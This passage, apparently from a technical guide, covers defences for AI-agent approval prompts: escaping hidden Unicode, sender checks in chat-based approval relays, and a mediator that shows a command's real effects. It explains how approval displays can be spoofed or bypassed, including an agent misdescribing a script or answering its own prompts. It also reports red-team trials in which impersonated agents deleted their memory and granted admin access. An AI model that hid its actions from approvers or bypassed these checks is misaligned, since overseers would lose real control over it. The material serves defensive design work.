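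Unicode normalisation looks like a simpler solution, and for quotation marks it fails. The form called NFKC replaces many variant characters with their plain equivalents:

| Character | After NFKC |
|---|---|
| Full-width quotation mark (U+FF02) | Straight quotation mark (U+0022) |
| The single character ﬁ (U+FB01) | The two letters f and i |
| Curly quotation marks (U+201C, U+201D) | Unchanged |
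| Zero-width space (U+200B) | Unchanged |
| Right-to-left override (U+202E) | Unchanged |
| Ukrainian і (U+0456) | Unchanged |

NFKC changes only characters that Unicode defines as variants of others. The full-width quotation mark, made for East Asian typesetting, is defined as a variant of the straight one, but the curly marks are separate punctuation. Normalisation can make things worse if a program escapes straight quotation marks before applying NFKC, because any full-width mark then becomes an unescaped straight one.

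Unicode Technical Standard #39 (UTS #39) defines a separate method for detecting look-alikes. Software computes a "skeleton" for each string by removing characters that are normally invisible and replacing every other character with a standard representative of its look-alike group. Two strings with the same skeleton are confusable. The comparison catches the Ukrainian і, and it also catches the false ending in `build” (empty folder)` because straight and curly double quotation marks both become a pair of apostrophes.

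A skeleton is only for comparing names and would be confusing to display. It replaces m with rn, so `modem.txt` and `modern.txt` both become `rnodern.txt`. A product can compute the skeleton in the background and warn the user when the project contains another folder with the same skeleton. It can also flag words that mix Latin and Cyrillic letters, which UTS #39 helps software detect.

A character allow-list can't catch look-alikes such as `modem` and `modern`, because both words use only ordinary English letters. Short codes that people have to copy can still avoid the most easily confused characters. For example, the five-letter codes that Claude Code uses to identify forwarded prompts never contain a lower-case l, which is easy to confuse with a capital I or the digit 1.

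### Containing the direction of text

Escaping every bidirectional control still doesn't guarantee the right order, because Hebrew and Arabic letters reorder text by themselves. Unicode's own documents write right-to-left letters as capitals to make this visible to English readers. In that notation, take a command that copies a folder with a Hebrew name to one called 2026:

```
stored:     cp ALBUM 2026
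displayed:  cp 2026 MUBLA
```

The number follows Hebrew letters, so the algorithm treats it as part of the Hebrew text and places it to the left of the name. The programmer sees the source and destination in the wrong order, even though nobody has tampered with the text and it contains no hidden character to escape.

Isolating each value fixes this. In UAX #9, the control character U+2068 opens an isolated stretch of text and U+2069 closes it. On web pages, the `bdi` element does the same. The algorithm then orders the text inside each stretch separately, and treats the stretch as a single neutral object when ordering the text around it. With both folder names isolated, the command reads `cp MUBLA 2026`, with the source first.

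Isolation has to come after escaping, because a value that contains its own U+2069 can close the isolated stretch early and affect the text that follows. An override inside the value also still works within the stretch, so `photo_txt.jpg` would look as wrong as before, although it could no longer disturb the rest of the prompt. Isolation has no effect in a terminal that doesn't apply the algorithm.

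### Length limits that show what is missing

Long text needs a limit, or else one enormous value pushes everything else off the screen. Cutting off the end is the worst choice for a command, since the most important part may come last. The old chat preview did this after 200 units, with three dots to show that something was missing but not how much. The current one keeps both ends:

```
cap(text, limit):
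    if text is within the limit:   output all of it
    else:
        output the start of text
        output a marker with the number of code points left out
        output the end of text
```

This also gives some protection when the list of invisible characters is incomplete. If the harness failed to recognise a blank character and let 400 copies through, the text after them would still reach the user, because 400 is far below the limit and the end of the text is kept even when the limit is exceeded. Claude Code applies the limit separately to each top-level field of a tool's input, so a long file no longer displaces the path where the agent wants to write it.

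The middle of a very long command is still hidden. The user can see from the marker that 6,000 code points are missing, but she can still approve the command from her phone. The October rule for recently blocked calls is stricter because it removes that option. It would suit forwarded prompts too, since a user who can't read the whole command on the phone could be sent to the terminal, where the same prompt is open. Refusing phone approval has a drawback, because agents do write long scripts for good reasons. In April, Anthropic moved in the opposite direction for file edits and began to shorten very long single lines, which had filled many screens.

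Escaping makes text longer, so it can push a preview past its length limit if the program applies the limit first. For example, 3,500 zero-width spaces become 28,000 visible characters. If the program applies the limit after escaping, it must avoid cutting a code in half. Chat apps also limit message length. Discord allows 2,000 characters in an ordinary message and Telegram 4,096, so the developer of a Discord connection has to split a full preview across several messages or the end will be cut off again.

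### Labels the agent cannot imitate

Quotation marks are a weak boundary between the product's words and the agent's because both share one line of text. Separate fields are stronger. If the prompt shows the tool in one row and the folder in another, the whole of a name such as `build” (empty folder)` stays in the folder's row, and users are unlikely to mistake "(empty folder)" for a remark by the product.

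The agent must not be able to create rows, though. In a plain-text message, a line break inside a value starts a new line, which could begin with a word like "Status:". Escaping line breaks or replacing them with spaces prevents this, but using spaces is less clear because `echo one` and `echo two` on separate lines would then look like a single command. Argument names need the same treatment as values, because the agent may be able to choose them. Kodathala and colleagues give "Verified by client" as an example of an argument name that imitates a trusted label. Their gateway lists all arguments in a separate section and puts `arg.` before each name. It puts the agent's explanation in a closed box labeled as untrusted.

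Put together, the defences run in this order:

```
for each field of the action:
    shown = escape(field)
    shown = cap(shown, limit)
    put isolate(shown) in a row of its own
ask the person
if the answer is yes:
    run the original action
```

The last line uses the original text because only the display copy can be cleaned safely. If the harness deleted hidden characters and ran the result, a request to delete `bui\u{200B}ld` would delete `build`, which the agent never asked for. If it ran the escaped text, the command would look for a folder with a backslash in its name and fail. Claude Code's forwarded prompts keep the two copies separate by design, because the reply contains only the prompt's code and an "allow" or "deny", not the text of the action.

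A product may clean up an action before asking for approval, as long as it shows and runs the same cleaned-up version. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway does this with email addresses by converting their domain names to the encoding that the internet's address system uses. In that encoding, a domain with look-alike letters from another alphabet becomes a visibly strange string that begins with `xn--`.

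### What this costs in other languages

Escaping barely inconveniences a programmer whose files all have English names, because she will rarely see a code unless something is wrong. But in some other languages, the same characters are part of ordinary spelling.

- **Persian** writers put a zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) between the prefix and the stem of many verbs, such as *mikhāham*, "I want". Deleting it joins letters that should stand apart, and escaping it puts a code in the middle of the word.
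- **Indic scripts** use joiners to choose between forms of a letter. In Sinhala, the word *Sri* in the name of Sri Lanka contains a zero-width joiner (U+200D).
- **Khmer** has no spaces between words, and writers often mark the boundaries with U+200B, the same character that separated the two `build` folders.
- **Hebrew and Arabic** mostly work without controls, but mixed text sometimes needs an invisible direction mark to keep punctuation or a number in its place. An allow-list limited to English characters would be far more damaging, since it would turn the whole name into codes.
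- **Joined emoji** fall apart. The woman at a computer is a woman (U+1F469), a joiner and a laptop (U+1F4BB), and the flag of Scotland is a black flag followed by six invisible characters.

An approval prompt full of escape codes is also a security problem, because a Persian user who sees `\u{200C}` in many file names will learn to ignore it, even in a name where it is a sign of deception.

A sensible allow-list therefore admits the letters of all living scripts and accepts joiners only where they have a function. Unicode publishes rules for this, based on the neighbouring letters. A joiner has no function between two Latin letters, so the prompt would still show the escape code in `bui\u{200D}ld` but would display the Persian verb normally. Overrides can still be escaped, because they are hardly ever needed in file names. Where doubt remains, a prompt can use an extra line to show the name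 twice, once in its natural form and once with every unusual character escaped, so that people can read it in their own language and still see the exact version.

### The same characters in other products

This problem also affects the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Its "elicitation" feature lets a tool's server send the user a question through the agent product (the client). In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues tested the feature with the protocol's Python library, version 2.3.0, using placeholder data and no real accounts. They sent a 521-character message that contained 400 blank Braille glyphs, a right-to-left override and 50 Korean fillers, so at most 70 characters were visible. The client received it byte for byte. Text that imitated trusted labels also arrived unchanged, while the tool paid a different account from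 the one in the message.

They count this as a successful attack on the documented use of the feature, which is a little harsh, because a library that carries messages should deliver them unaltered, for the same reason that a harness should run the original command. The client that displays the question should clean the text. The test ended where the message reached a client, so it doesn't show what users of any particular product would have seen, but it does show that a client can't assume the text has already been cleaned. The finding concerns only the simpler form, and the standard directs sensitive questions to another mode, which sends the user to a web page.

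OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, does better. Its approval card for shell commands escapes invisible characters, limits the length of the text and removes secrets. Kodathala and colleagues found this by reading the released code of version 2026.10.3. They didn't run it, so they haven't confirmed that it handles every character as intended. None of the other nine agent runtimes they examined came with a card that both escapes invisible characters and limits the text's length.

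An approval display can omit important information even when it contains no deceptive characters. The sample approval card of the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents, shows a name that the merchant chooses, without limiting its length or handling invisible characters. It does not show the merchant's identifier, which the payment uses. Two merchants can therefore look the same on the card even if both names consist of plain English letters. The solution is to show the identifier as well.

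In the MCP test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced byte-for-byte identical requests, and both went through after the user's side answered "accept". The server's message mentioned neither the amount nor the account, so no way of handling its characters could have distinguished the two payments.

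## Approvals answered in chat apps: whose reply counts

Even when the preview on a phone is accurate, the wrong person may answer the prompt. In a chat app, the harness receives the answer as a message, so software has to establish who sent it and which prompt it answers.

Claude Code has had an approval relay since v2.1.81, released in March 2026. Anthropic wrote in the release notes that certain servers "can forward tool approval prompts to your phone". The relay is part of channels, a feature Anthropic still described as a research preview in November. A channel is an MCP server that runs on the user's computer and passes messages between a Claude Code session and another service. The preview includes channels for Telegram, Discord and iMessage, and developers can write their own.

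### How a prompt reaches the phone and the answer comes back

Suppose the programmer has connected Claude Code to Telegram and is at lunch when the agent requests `rm -r build`. When the session started, the channel server declared two capabilities. The first, `claude/channel`, lets it push messages into the session. The second, `claude/channel/permission`, opts in to the relay, and without it Claude Code forwards no prompts. In Anthropic's reference for developers, the rest happens in five steps:

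1. Claude Code opens the approval prompt in the terminal as usual. It also creates a five-letter code, for example `kwmtz`, and sends it to the channel server with the tool's name, a description of the action and a preview of the tool's input.
2. The server turns these into a message and sends it to her Telegram chat.
3. She replies `yes kwmtz`.
4. The server checks that the reply came from a permitted account. It then sends Claude Code a verdict, which consists of the code and the word "allow".
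5. Claude Code finds the open prompt with that code, closes it in the terminal and runs the command.

A user can answer an approval prompt in the chat app or at her computer, and Claude Code applies whichever answer arrives first. If a colleague at her desk presses no while she is still typing yes in the chat app, his answer counts and hers has no effect. A reply with a mistyped code also has no effect, and the prompt stays open.

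An "allow" or "deny" from the phone applies to one call, so users can't save a "don't ask again" rule from a chat as they can in the terminal. Claude Code also asks only in the terminal whether to trust a project and whether to accept a new MCP server. This is sensible because both answers affect much more than one command.

The server determines what she sees on the phone. Anthropic lets developers leave out the input preview if they have room for only one line. As of May 2026, its own sample server sends only the tool's name and the description, which Claude normally writes when the tool call is a shell command. Someone using a server built from the sample would therefore approve the agent's summary without seeing `rm -r build`, and removing misleading characters from the preview wouldn't protect them.

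### Who checks the sender

Claude Code checks the code in a verdict but not the person behind it. The verdict has no field for a name or an account, so Claude Code relies on the server to have checked the sender, and the verdict gives it no way to record who approved. For this reason, Anthropic tells developers to declare the permission capability only if their server authenticates senders. In simplified form, the server handles each incoming message like this:

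```
on message(sender_id, text):
    if sender_id is not on the list:
        ignore the message
    else if text is "yes" or "no" followed by a code:
        send the verdict to Claude Code
    else:
        pass text to the model as chat
```

The check has to use the sender's identifier, not the chat's. The difference hardly matters in a private conversation, but in a group, checking the chat's identifier would let any member approve.

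If she replies "approve it" without the code, the last branch applies, so the text goes to the model as an ordinary message and the prompt stays open.

On Telegram and Discord, the user starts the list by pairing her own account. She sends the bot any message, it replies with a pairing code, and she approves the code in her Claude Code session. The server then adds her account's identifier to the list. A stranger who finds the bot can also ask for a code, but it is useless unless somebody approves it in the session. On iMessage, the server reads the user's own addresses from the computer's message database and accepts messages from them without pairing. She adds other people by phone number or email address.

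One list determines who may chat with the agent and who may approve its actions. Anthropic warns users to add only people they trust with that authority. If the programmer adds a colleague to let him ask how the tests are going, the colleague can also approve the deletion of her folder, even if he suggested it himself.

### How OpenClaw chooses its approvers

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, supports many more chat apps and handles the right to approve separately. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* explains that the owner can have approval prompts for shell commands sent to the chat where the request began, to other chats, or to both. People answer with `/approve`, the request's identifier and one of three decisions: `allow-once`, `allow-always` or `deny`. Some apps show buttons instead, and people on WhatsApp and Signal can answer with an emoji reaction.

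OpenClaw accepts answers to a Telegram approval prompt only from numeric user IDs that the owner has listed as approvers or as her own, even if everyone in the group can see the prompt. A colleague can therefore ask the agent for something that only the owner can approve. By default, OpenClaw sends the prompt to the approvers in private messages, so the rest of the group doesn't see it.

The rules for Slack and Microsoft Teams are looser. In both, anyone with permission to give the agent commands in a conversation can also approve requests from that conversation with `/approve`. Slack also has a stricter option that sends listed approvers private messages with buttons. OpenClaw doesn't list Teams among the apps with this feature. If three colleagues may command the agent in a Teams chat, any of them can request the deletion of `build` and then approve it. A team of equals may be happy with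 that, but the approval step then gives the requester a chance to reconsider without requiring anyone else to review the request.

The `allow-always` answer grants broader permission than any answer Claude Code accepts from a phone. In OpenClaw's allowlist mode, it saves the program's location as permitted, and by default that entry allows the program to run with any arguments. Answering `allow-always` to `rm -r build` may therefore also permit `rm -r docs`.

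If nobody approves or denies a request within 30 minutes (the owner can change this limit), OpenClaw treats it as denied. It then resumes the agent's main session with a message that the command didn't run, so the model doesn't have to infer this from a missing result.

Developers who build their own approval step can also get the approver's identity. Chat SDK's *Approvals* documents a function in a chat bot toolkit that posts a card with two buttons and pauses the program, for days if necessary, while it waits for a user to click. The function returns the decision, the user who made it, and whether the time ran out. The program can then check the user against a list and record the name. Claude Code can do neither with the verdicts it receives.

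### Three cases from a two-week trial

These products compare account identifiers in software. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed what can happen when the model decides who is speaking. They ran six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines for two weeks. The agents had email accounts, file storage and access to two private Discord servers. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

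The agents could run shell commands and had no restrictions on their tools, so the trial tested the models' judgment about people rather than OpenClaw's approval prompts.

A researcher who did not own an agent changed their Discord display name to the owner's. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent detected the change because the researcher's permanent Discord user ID had stayed the same. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent had no earlier conversation there to compare with, and it accepted the name. It then deleted the files that held its memory and settings and gave someone else administrative access.

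Another researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly refused to cooperate, because the story was false. But they checked it by asking the owner's Discord account, and a thief controlling that account would have given the same reassuring answer. Each agent also became more confident because the other agreed, although both were relying on the same account. They rejected every other kind of proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost her accounts would have had no way to convince them.

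**Confirmation from the requester.** A third researcher asked an agent to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails and suggested resetting its whole email setup. She approved, and approved again when the agent asked a second time. The reset cut the agent off from its email, and the owner had to reinstall the setup by hand. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The agent checked twice before taking a drastic step, but it asked only the person who wanted the deletion and never the owner.

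Shapira and colleagues didn't try to measure how often such failures occur. They reason that a single counterexample is enough to prove that a weakness exists. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and the team didn't record every failed attempt, so the paper can't be used to calculate a success rate. The cases also can't be used to rank the models, because the team made no controlled comparison. The agent in the first and third cases ran on Kimi, and the two in the second ran on Claude. The cases are most useful for testing the design of an approval relay, by checking whether it would have stopped them.

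### What a reply has to prove

The first case shows that a display name can't establish who sent a reply, because anyone can copy it. Most chat platforms also give each account an identifier that the user can't change. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's Discord ID into the agent's instructions, which would have let the agent compare it with the sender's ID in the new channel. Ordinary software makes this comparison more reliably than an agent does. Another agent in the trial mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, even though they carried its own user ID.

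**A list of approvers.** The third case shows why the list of people who may approve actions should be separate from the list of people who may talk to the agent. In a shared chat, barring people from approving their own requests may also make sense. PoshBot's *Command Approvals*, from an older chat bot that runs commands for administrators, describes both ideas. An administrator names the groups that may approve a command and can require approval from a peer. This doesn't help a programmer working alone with her own agent, since she is both requester and approver.

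A single-use code prevents a late reply from approving the wrong request. Suppose an agent asks a user to approve deleting `build`, but her reply is delayed for an hour because she is on a train. By then a colleague has answered that prompt, and the agent is asking about deleting `docs`. A bare "yes" would look like approval for the new request, while `yes kwmtz`, which contains the first prompt's code, has no effect. Making the code expire prevents approvals based on outdated information. If a prompt stays open from Friday to Monday, someone may have put the only copy of a file into `build` without her knowing.

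Each Claude Code approval code has five characters drawn from a set of 25 letters, which gives 25⁵, or about 9.8 million, possibilities. A lucky guess is therefore very unlikely, but everyone in a group chat can read the code, so it doesn't work as a password. It only shows which request a reply answers, and the sender check is still needed to identify who replied.

When users approve with a button or a fixed reply, software can read the decision, whereas a model has to judge whether free text such as "sure, if you think so" is consent. Buttons also spare the user from copying a code. In Google Chat, OpenClaw's buttons send back only a meaningless token, and OpenClaw looks up the request and the decision in its own records. An emoji reaction is attached to a particular message, so it is clear which request it answers, but people also use reactions casually. On Signal, OpenClaw accepts them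 only from accounts that the owner has explicitly named.

**The agent should have no way to answer its own requests.** On Telegram and Discord, the agent writes through a bot with its own account, so its messages fail the sender check unless someone adds the bot to the list of approvers. But if the approver is logged in to Telegram on the computer where the agent controls a browser, the agent may be able to write as her. An agent with enough access could also edit the file that contains the list. iMessage needs particular care, because a server on the approver's own Mac presumably sends the agent's messages from her account and then has to tell them apart from hers.

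An unanswered request must never count as approval. By default, Claude Code usually waits for an answer, which keeps the folder safe but stops the work. Since 6 November 2026, a setting described in Anthropic's changelog has let Claude Code instead deny any call that would wait for a prompt, so the agent can continue. The user is then not asked, so this setting suits runs that nobody is watching.

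The documented products meet these requirements to different degrees:

| Requirement | Claude Code's relay | OpenClaw on Telegram | OpenClaw on Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable identifier | User ID on Telegram and Discord; phone number or email address on iMessage | Numeric user ID | Depends on the chat's ordinary access rules |
| List of approvers | Same list as for chatting | Separate list, or the owner's accounts | Everyone who may give commands in the chat |
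| One-time code that expires | One prompt per code; no time limit | One request per identifier; 30 minutes by default | One request per identifier; 30 minutes by default |
| Fixed form of answer | Yes or no with the code | Button or `/approve` command | `/approve` command |
| Agent cannot answer | Depends on the agent's access to the computer | Depends on the agent's access to the computer | Depends on the agent's access to the computer |
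| No answer | Waits, or denies at once if the user chose that setting | Denies | Denies |

Claude Code's relay and OpenClaw on Telegram would both have stopped the copied name, because they compare account IDs. OpenClaw on Telegram would also have stopped the self-confirmed reset if the reset went through a prompt and the requester was not an approver. With Claude Code, the requester could have approved the reset herself if the owner had put her on the list so that she could chat. None of the three would have detected a stolen account, because a thief writing from the owner's account has the right identifier, is on the right list and can read the code in the chat.

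### What the convenience costs

Besides saving the user a walk back to her desk, the relay may keep her from turning off most approval prompts. Without it, the session stops at the first prompt and waits until she returns. For unattended use, Anthropic also mentions a flag that skips most prompts, though it recommends this only in environments the user trusts. A user who often comes back to a stalled agent may well turn the flag on. A prompt on the phone is a weaker safeguard than one in the terminal, but it is much better than no prompt.

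In exchange, she has to trust more parties. Telegram delivers both the question and the answer, so she depends on it to report the sender's identity correctly and to keep the commands private. The channel server receives every code, so a faulty or malicious server could approve anything without asking her. During the preview, Claude Code accepts only channel plugins that Anthropic has reviewed and approved, unless a developer uses a special flag for testing. On Team and Enterprise plans, channels stay off until the organisation's owner enables them.

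Anyone who can use the approver's account can also answer for her, such as a friend who borrows her unlocked phone or someone who finds Telegram still open on a shared computer. This is probably the most likely way for an approval to go wrong, and no check on the account can catch it. A signed approval made on the phone itself could at least prevent the chat platform and the channel server from faking her answer.

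NVIDIA separates chat from approval in NemoClaw, its package for running OpenClaw in a closed-off environment. According to NVIDIA's *Which Agent Stack Lets Operators Approve or Deny OpenClaw Network Requests* (2026), operators can give the agent tasks over Telegram from any device, but they approve or deny blocked network requests in a terminal program. Someone who stole an operator's Telegram account could still misdirect the agent but couldn't open new network connections for it. However, operators have to get to a terminal to answer a request.

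A developer who writes a channel server for Claude Code can have it forward only some approval prompts to the phone. The server receives the tool's name with each request, and any prompt it doesn't forward waits in the terminal. It could forward file edits, where a mistaken approval is usually easy to undo, and leave prompts for tools that spend money or publish something in the terminal. Shell commands are harder to sort by tool name, because `rm -r build` and a command that wipes a backup both arrive as Bash. The server would have to judge them by the preview or leave them all in the terminal.

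## The Consent Integrity prototype: showing the action instead of the agent's description

Suppose the agent asks to run `python3 tidy.py` and describes the command as "Remove temporary files", but the script deletes the `build` folder. The right person can approve the command on her own phone and still lose the folder. Even if the prompt shows the exact command, with no deceptive characters, the agent's description is her only account of what the script does unless she opens it.

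Weng's June 2026 paper starts from the problem that hostile text in a web page, once it has taken over an agent, also influences the description the user relies on to notice the takeover. He calls the missing property Consent Integrity, which combines trusted rendering with binding. Vendors that received a report of forged prompts classified the problem as outside their threat models, which Weng takes as a sign that the field hasn't settled what an approval should guarantee.

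### What you see is what you sign

Cryptographers had the same problem with digital signatures. A signature proves that someone's key signed certain bits, but not that those bits match what the signer saw on screen. The requirement that they match is called "what you see is what you sign", or WYSIWYS. In *Robust WYSIWYS*, Josang and Alfayyadh (2008) argue that signing on a general-purpose computer is untrustworthy in principle, because it is extremely difficult to assess whether the machine is intact. Their method applies directly only to plain ASCII text, and documents with more elaborate formatting would need their own layout language.

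Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the slogan "intrinsically wrong", since nobody ever sees the bits. The signer sees what some software made of them. They separate two requirements. The display and the signing device must receive the same bits, which a proper system design can ensure. The display must also interpret the bits correctly, and they express this as

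`F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)`

where `F_S` is everything the signer's computer does to turn the document into something readable, `F_V` is the same for whoever checks the signature later, and `≡` means that the two results have the same meaning. They needn't look the same. A faxed order is still valid when the copy is poor, provided it is complete and unambiguous. In an agent's approval prompt there is usually no second reader, and execution takes that place: what the programmer understands from the prompt has to match what the computer then does.

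Hardware wallets, small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys and sign transactions, apply this principle. Ledger's *The Importance of the Trusted Display and Secure Execution* (2020) describes a device in which the same tamper-resistant chip stores the keys and drives the screen. Malware on the user's computer can swap the recipient's address while the computer still displays the correct one, but the wallet shows the address it is about to sign. Trezor, another manufacturer, points out that users can't tell from its display whether the address they were given was the right one to begin with.

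For complicated transactions, a trusted screen wasn't enough. Many transactions now call a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, and the call is a long string of hexadecimal data. Trezor's *Clear Signing* explains that the device would show only a hash or the words "Data Present", so the user had to rely on the description on the computer's screen, which malware can alter. Wallet makers call this blind signing. According to *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), many users routinely click through such prompts. In February 2025, signers at the exchange Bybit approved what they believed were routine transactions, and thieves took about $1.5 billion, as Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recounts. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends recomputing the transaction's hash on a separate secure computer and comparing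 it byte by byte with the wallet's. A match would show the signers that nobody had swapped the transaction, but they still couldn't tell from the hash what the transaction does.

Trezor's 2026 remedy decodes the call on the device, using a published descriptor of what a contract's functions and parameters mean. If the registry has no descriptor for a contract, the device shows the hash and a warning instead.

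### Two differences for agents

Weng argues that agents make WYSIWYS harder, partly because the component that writes the description may be compromised. This problem is less new than he suggests, since the computer attached to a hardware wallet also supplies a description and may also be compromised. But the wallet's owner already has a separate trusted device, while an agent's user has nothing comparable until somebody builds it. Weng proposes a mediator, a program that sits between the agent and the computer and receives each action before it takes effect.

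The other difference is that the real action is a low-level event that software has to interpret. A simple payment consists of an amount and a recipient. When an agent runs a command, the operating system receives a request to start a program with certain arguments, and the consequences depend on the program, the files it reads and whatever it downloads. Weng writes that this need for interpretation has no analogue in classical WYSIWYS, where the signed object is already the meaningful one. Blind signing suggests that the difference is one of degree, though a large one. Someone can describe a contract's functions once for everybody, whereas `python3 tidy.py` runs whatever is in `tidy.py`, which the agent may have written a minute ago.

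### Four conditions and a weaker version

Consent Integrity has four conditions. Let A be an action and R(A) what the mediator shows the person.

1. Truthful rendering: the mediator computes R(A) from A itself and never from the agent's words.
2. Faithfulness: R(A) includes the facts about A that matter for security. Weng lists network connections and their destinations, running code from the network, reading credentials, irreversible destruction, gaining privileges, and writing outside the trusted workspace. Encoding the command must not hide them.
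3. Trusted path: the agent can't draw on the prompt, cover it or answer it.
4. Binding: no other action runs under the approval the person gave for A.

Trusted rendering, as this reference uses the term, covers the first two and part of the third.

Nobody can fully meet the second condition, because no analyser can work out what every program will do. The standard example is a compiled program without its source code. Weng therefore weakens this condition and leaves the other three unchanged. In the weaker version, the mediator must show every relevant fact that a given analyser can soundly extract. If the analyser can't classify something, the mediator must present it as uninspectable or high-risk. The goal is to prevent any "silent approval bypass", in which a dangerous action runs although the mediator neither named the danger nor flagged the action.

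In the example, the mediator would read `tidy.py`, find the deletion and report it to the programmer. If `tidy` were a compiled program of unknown origin, the mediator could report only that it couldn't inspect the program, which would be accurate but not much help to her.

An analyser can fully meet the weaker definition and still be useless if it marks every action uninspectable. An analyser that misclassifies a dangerous command as harmless is worse, because no flag appears. Knowing that a product meets the definition is therefore of little use without measuring how often it fails to flag dangerous actions and how often ordinary work triggers a prompt.

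### What Weng built and what he assumed

| Part of the mediator | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Total mediation | A sandbox forces every command, file write, network request and tool call through the mediator | Assumed |
| Analyser | Strips padding, undoes encodings and extracts the security facts | Built |
| Script inspection | Reads the local script that a command would run | Built |
| File history | Records whether a file was written by the agent, compiled locally or downloaded | Built, with rules of thumb |
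| Risk sorting | Asks the person only about a named danger or an uninspectable action | Built |
| Renderer | Writes the prompt from the analyser's findings and labels the agent's own description as untrusted | Built |
| Trusted path | Shows the prompt and collects the answer where the agent can't interfere | Assumed |
| Binding | Refuses an action whose digest differs from that of the approved one | Built |

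The implemented parts total about 500 lines of Python, and the analyser takes an average of 0.056 milliseconds per command. The file history reduces the number of prompts. If the mediator observed the agent writing `tidy.py`, the analyser has already checked the contents and can reuse its verdict. If the agent downloaded the file, running it counts as running code from the network. A program that the agent compiled locally counts as inspectable, even though the build may have included third-party packages that nobody examined.

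The assumed parts keep the agent from going around the prompt. If the agent can start a program without the mediator, the quality of the rendering makes no difference. Weng considers the trusted path weakest in a plain terminal on a shared machine and strongest over a separate channel. He tested a stand-in program rather than a live agent. The program described one action and attempted another, and the mediator refused all three actions that the program swapped after approval. Weng calls this a check that the code is correct, and three cases can't support much more than that.

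### What the analyser missed and what it flagged

For the main test, Weng used GTFOBins so that he wouldn't be choosing the commands himself. It is a community catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, for example to read protected files or gain privileges. His software turned the catalogue's entries into 1,330 concrete commands from 478 programs. The analyser flagged 90.0% of them and silently passed the other 10.0%. To measure the burden on normal work, he tested 28,798 commands for 6,503 tools from tldr, a community collection of everyday usage examples. The analyser marked 87.0% of these uninspectable.

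The full breakdown, with some of the shares calculated from Weng's counts, is less flattering than the 90%:

| Analyser's result | Misuse (GTFOBins) | Ordinary use (tldr) |
|---|---|---|
| Named a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Passed without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

Two thirds of the flagged misuse carried only the "uninspectable" label, which was more common on ordinary commands than on misuse, so a person who saw it would have no reason to think the command especially dangerous. The named dangers are more informative, since they appeared over three times as often on misuse as on ordinary commands. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because tldr covers thousands of obscure tools and GTFOBins concentrates on standard ones. The 87% is also probably too high for a real working day, because a tool that hardly anyone installs counts as much in tldr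 as one a programmer uses every hour.

The 133 silent passes vary in seriousness. Eighty-five wrote to scratch directories such as `/tmp`, which the analyser doesn't count as outside the project. Nineteen wrote files inside the project that become dangerous only if a later step uses them. Eight were basic commands such as `mkdir`, which creates a folder. The remaining 21 are the clearest failures because they used a lesser-known feature of an otherwise harmless tool.

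An earlier version had passed 15.0%. Weng then added a rule for writes outside the project, broadened the detection of credential reads, and made the analyser inspect nested commands. If he found these gaps by studying the GTFOBins failures, the catalogue was no longer an entirely independent test, and the analyser might pass more than 10% of commands from a new source.

Weng also wrote a small test set with 22 deceptive cases and ten harmless workflows. The analyser explained 17 of the deceptive cases, flagged the other five as suspect and passed none. A prompt that relied on the agent's description would have led to approval of all 22. The analyser raised no false alarms on the harmless workflows. Weng warns against reading much into these results, because he wrote both the analyser and the cases. His earlier version had also missed nothing in its own test set, yet it passed common misuses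 of trusted tools. The harmless workflows have a similar limitation, since none of them caused a false alarm but the analyser marked most of tldr as uninspectable.

### Why one list drives both errors

Both kinds of error come largely from the trust list, which names the tools the analyser may clear without asking. Every silent pass involved a tool on the list. In tldr, 83.4% of all commands were uninspectable only because their tool wasn't on it.

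Suppose the programmer is tired of prompts about her text editor and adds it to the list, so her ordinary edits now go through without a prompt. But many editors can also start other programs, and if the analyser doesn't recognise that use, it goes through too. Removing the editor from the list reverses both effects. An empty list would eliminate silent passes but make nearly everything uninspectable, and she would soon be approving prompts without reading them.

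Weng concludes that a mediator which only examines commands before they run can choose a point on this trade-off but can't avoid it. He measured only one list, so the shape of the curve is unknown. Better analysis produced the drop from 15% to 10% without shortening the list. A program that observes what a tool does as it runs might do even better, but Weng leaves that to future work. For some commands, a sandbox is another way to avoid the trade-off, because software that can't reach anything valuable needs less interpretation.

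Adding a contract to the wallets' registry of descriptors gives users a better explanation of what they are approving, whereas adding a tool to Weng's trust list removes the approval prompt. Coding agents could borrow the wallet approach for tools with fixed parameters, such as one that sends email, and replace "uninspectable" with a sentence about the recipient and the attachment. Descriptors wouldn't help much with a shell that runs arbitrary scripts. Someone would also have to maintain them, and a wrong one would mislead everybody who relied on it. Ledger's *Clear Signing* explains that the wallet registry now sits under the Ethereum Foundation, where no single vendor controls it.

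### The Verifiable Action Card in a browser

Actions in a web browser are easier to interpret. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a version of the idea for agents that click and type on web pages. When an agent presses a button, the effect depends mainly on the form behind it, which has a destination and a set of named fields. The page's author can give the button any label, whatever the form does. On one of their test pages, a button marked "Save draft" orders a payment.

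Their software takes a click through five steps:

1. It marks all text from the page as untrusted before the model reads it.
2. Before an action that may be irreversible, it reads the destination, recipient, amount and any file from the form.
3. It compares these with the instruction the user typed. It raises a warning if the user never mentioned the recipient or the amount, or if she asked only for information and the agent is about to submit something.
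4. It shows the result on a card in the browser's own interface, with special characters escaped and "Deny" as the default. The page has no access to this part of the window.
5. When the browser sends the form, the software compares the recipient and amount with the approved ones and stops if they differ.

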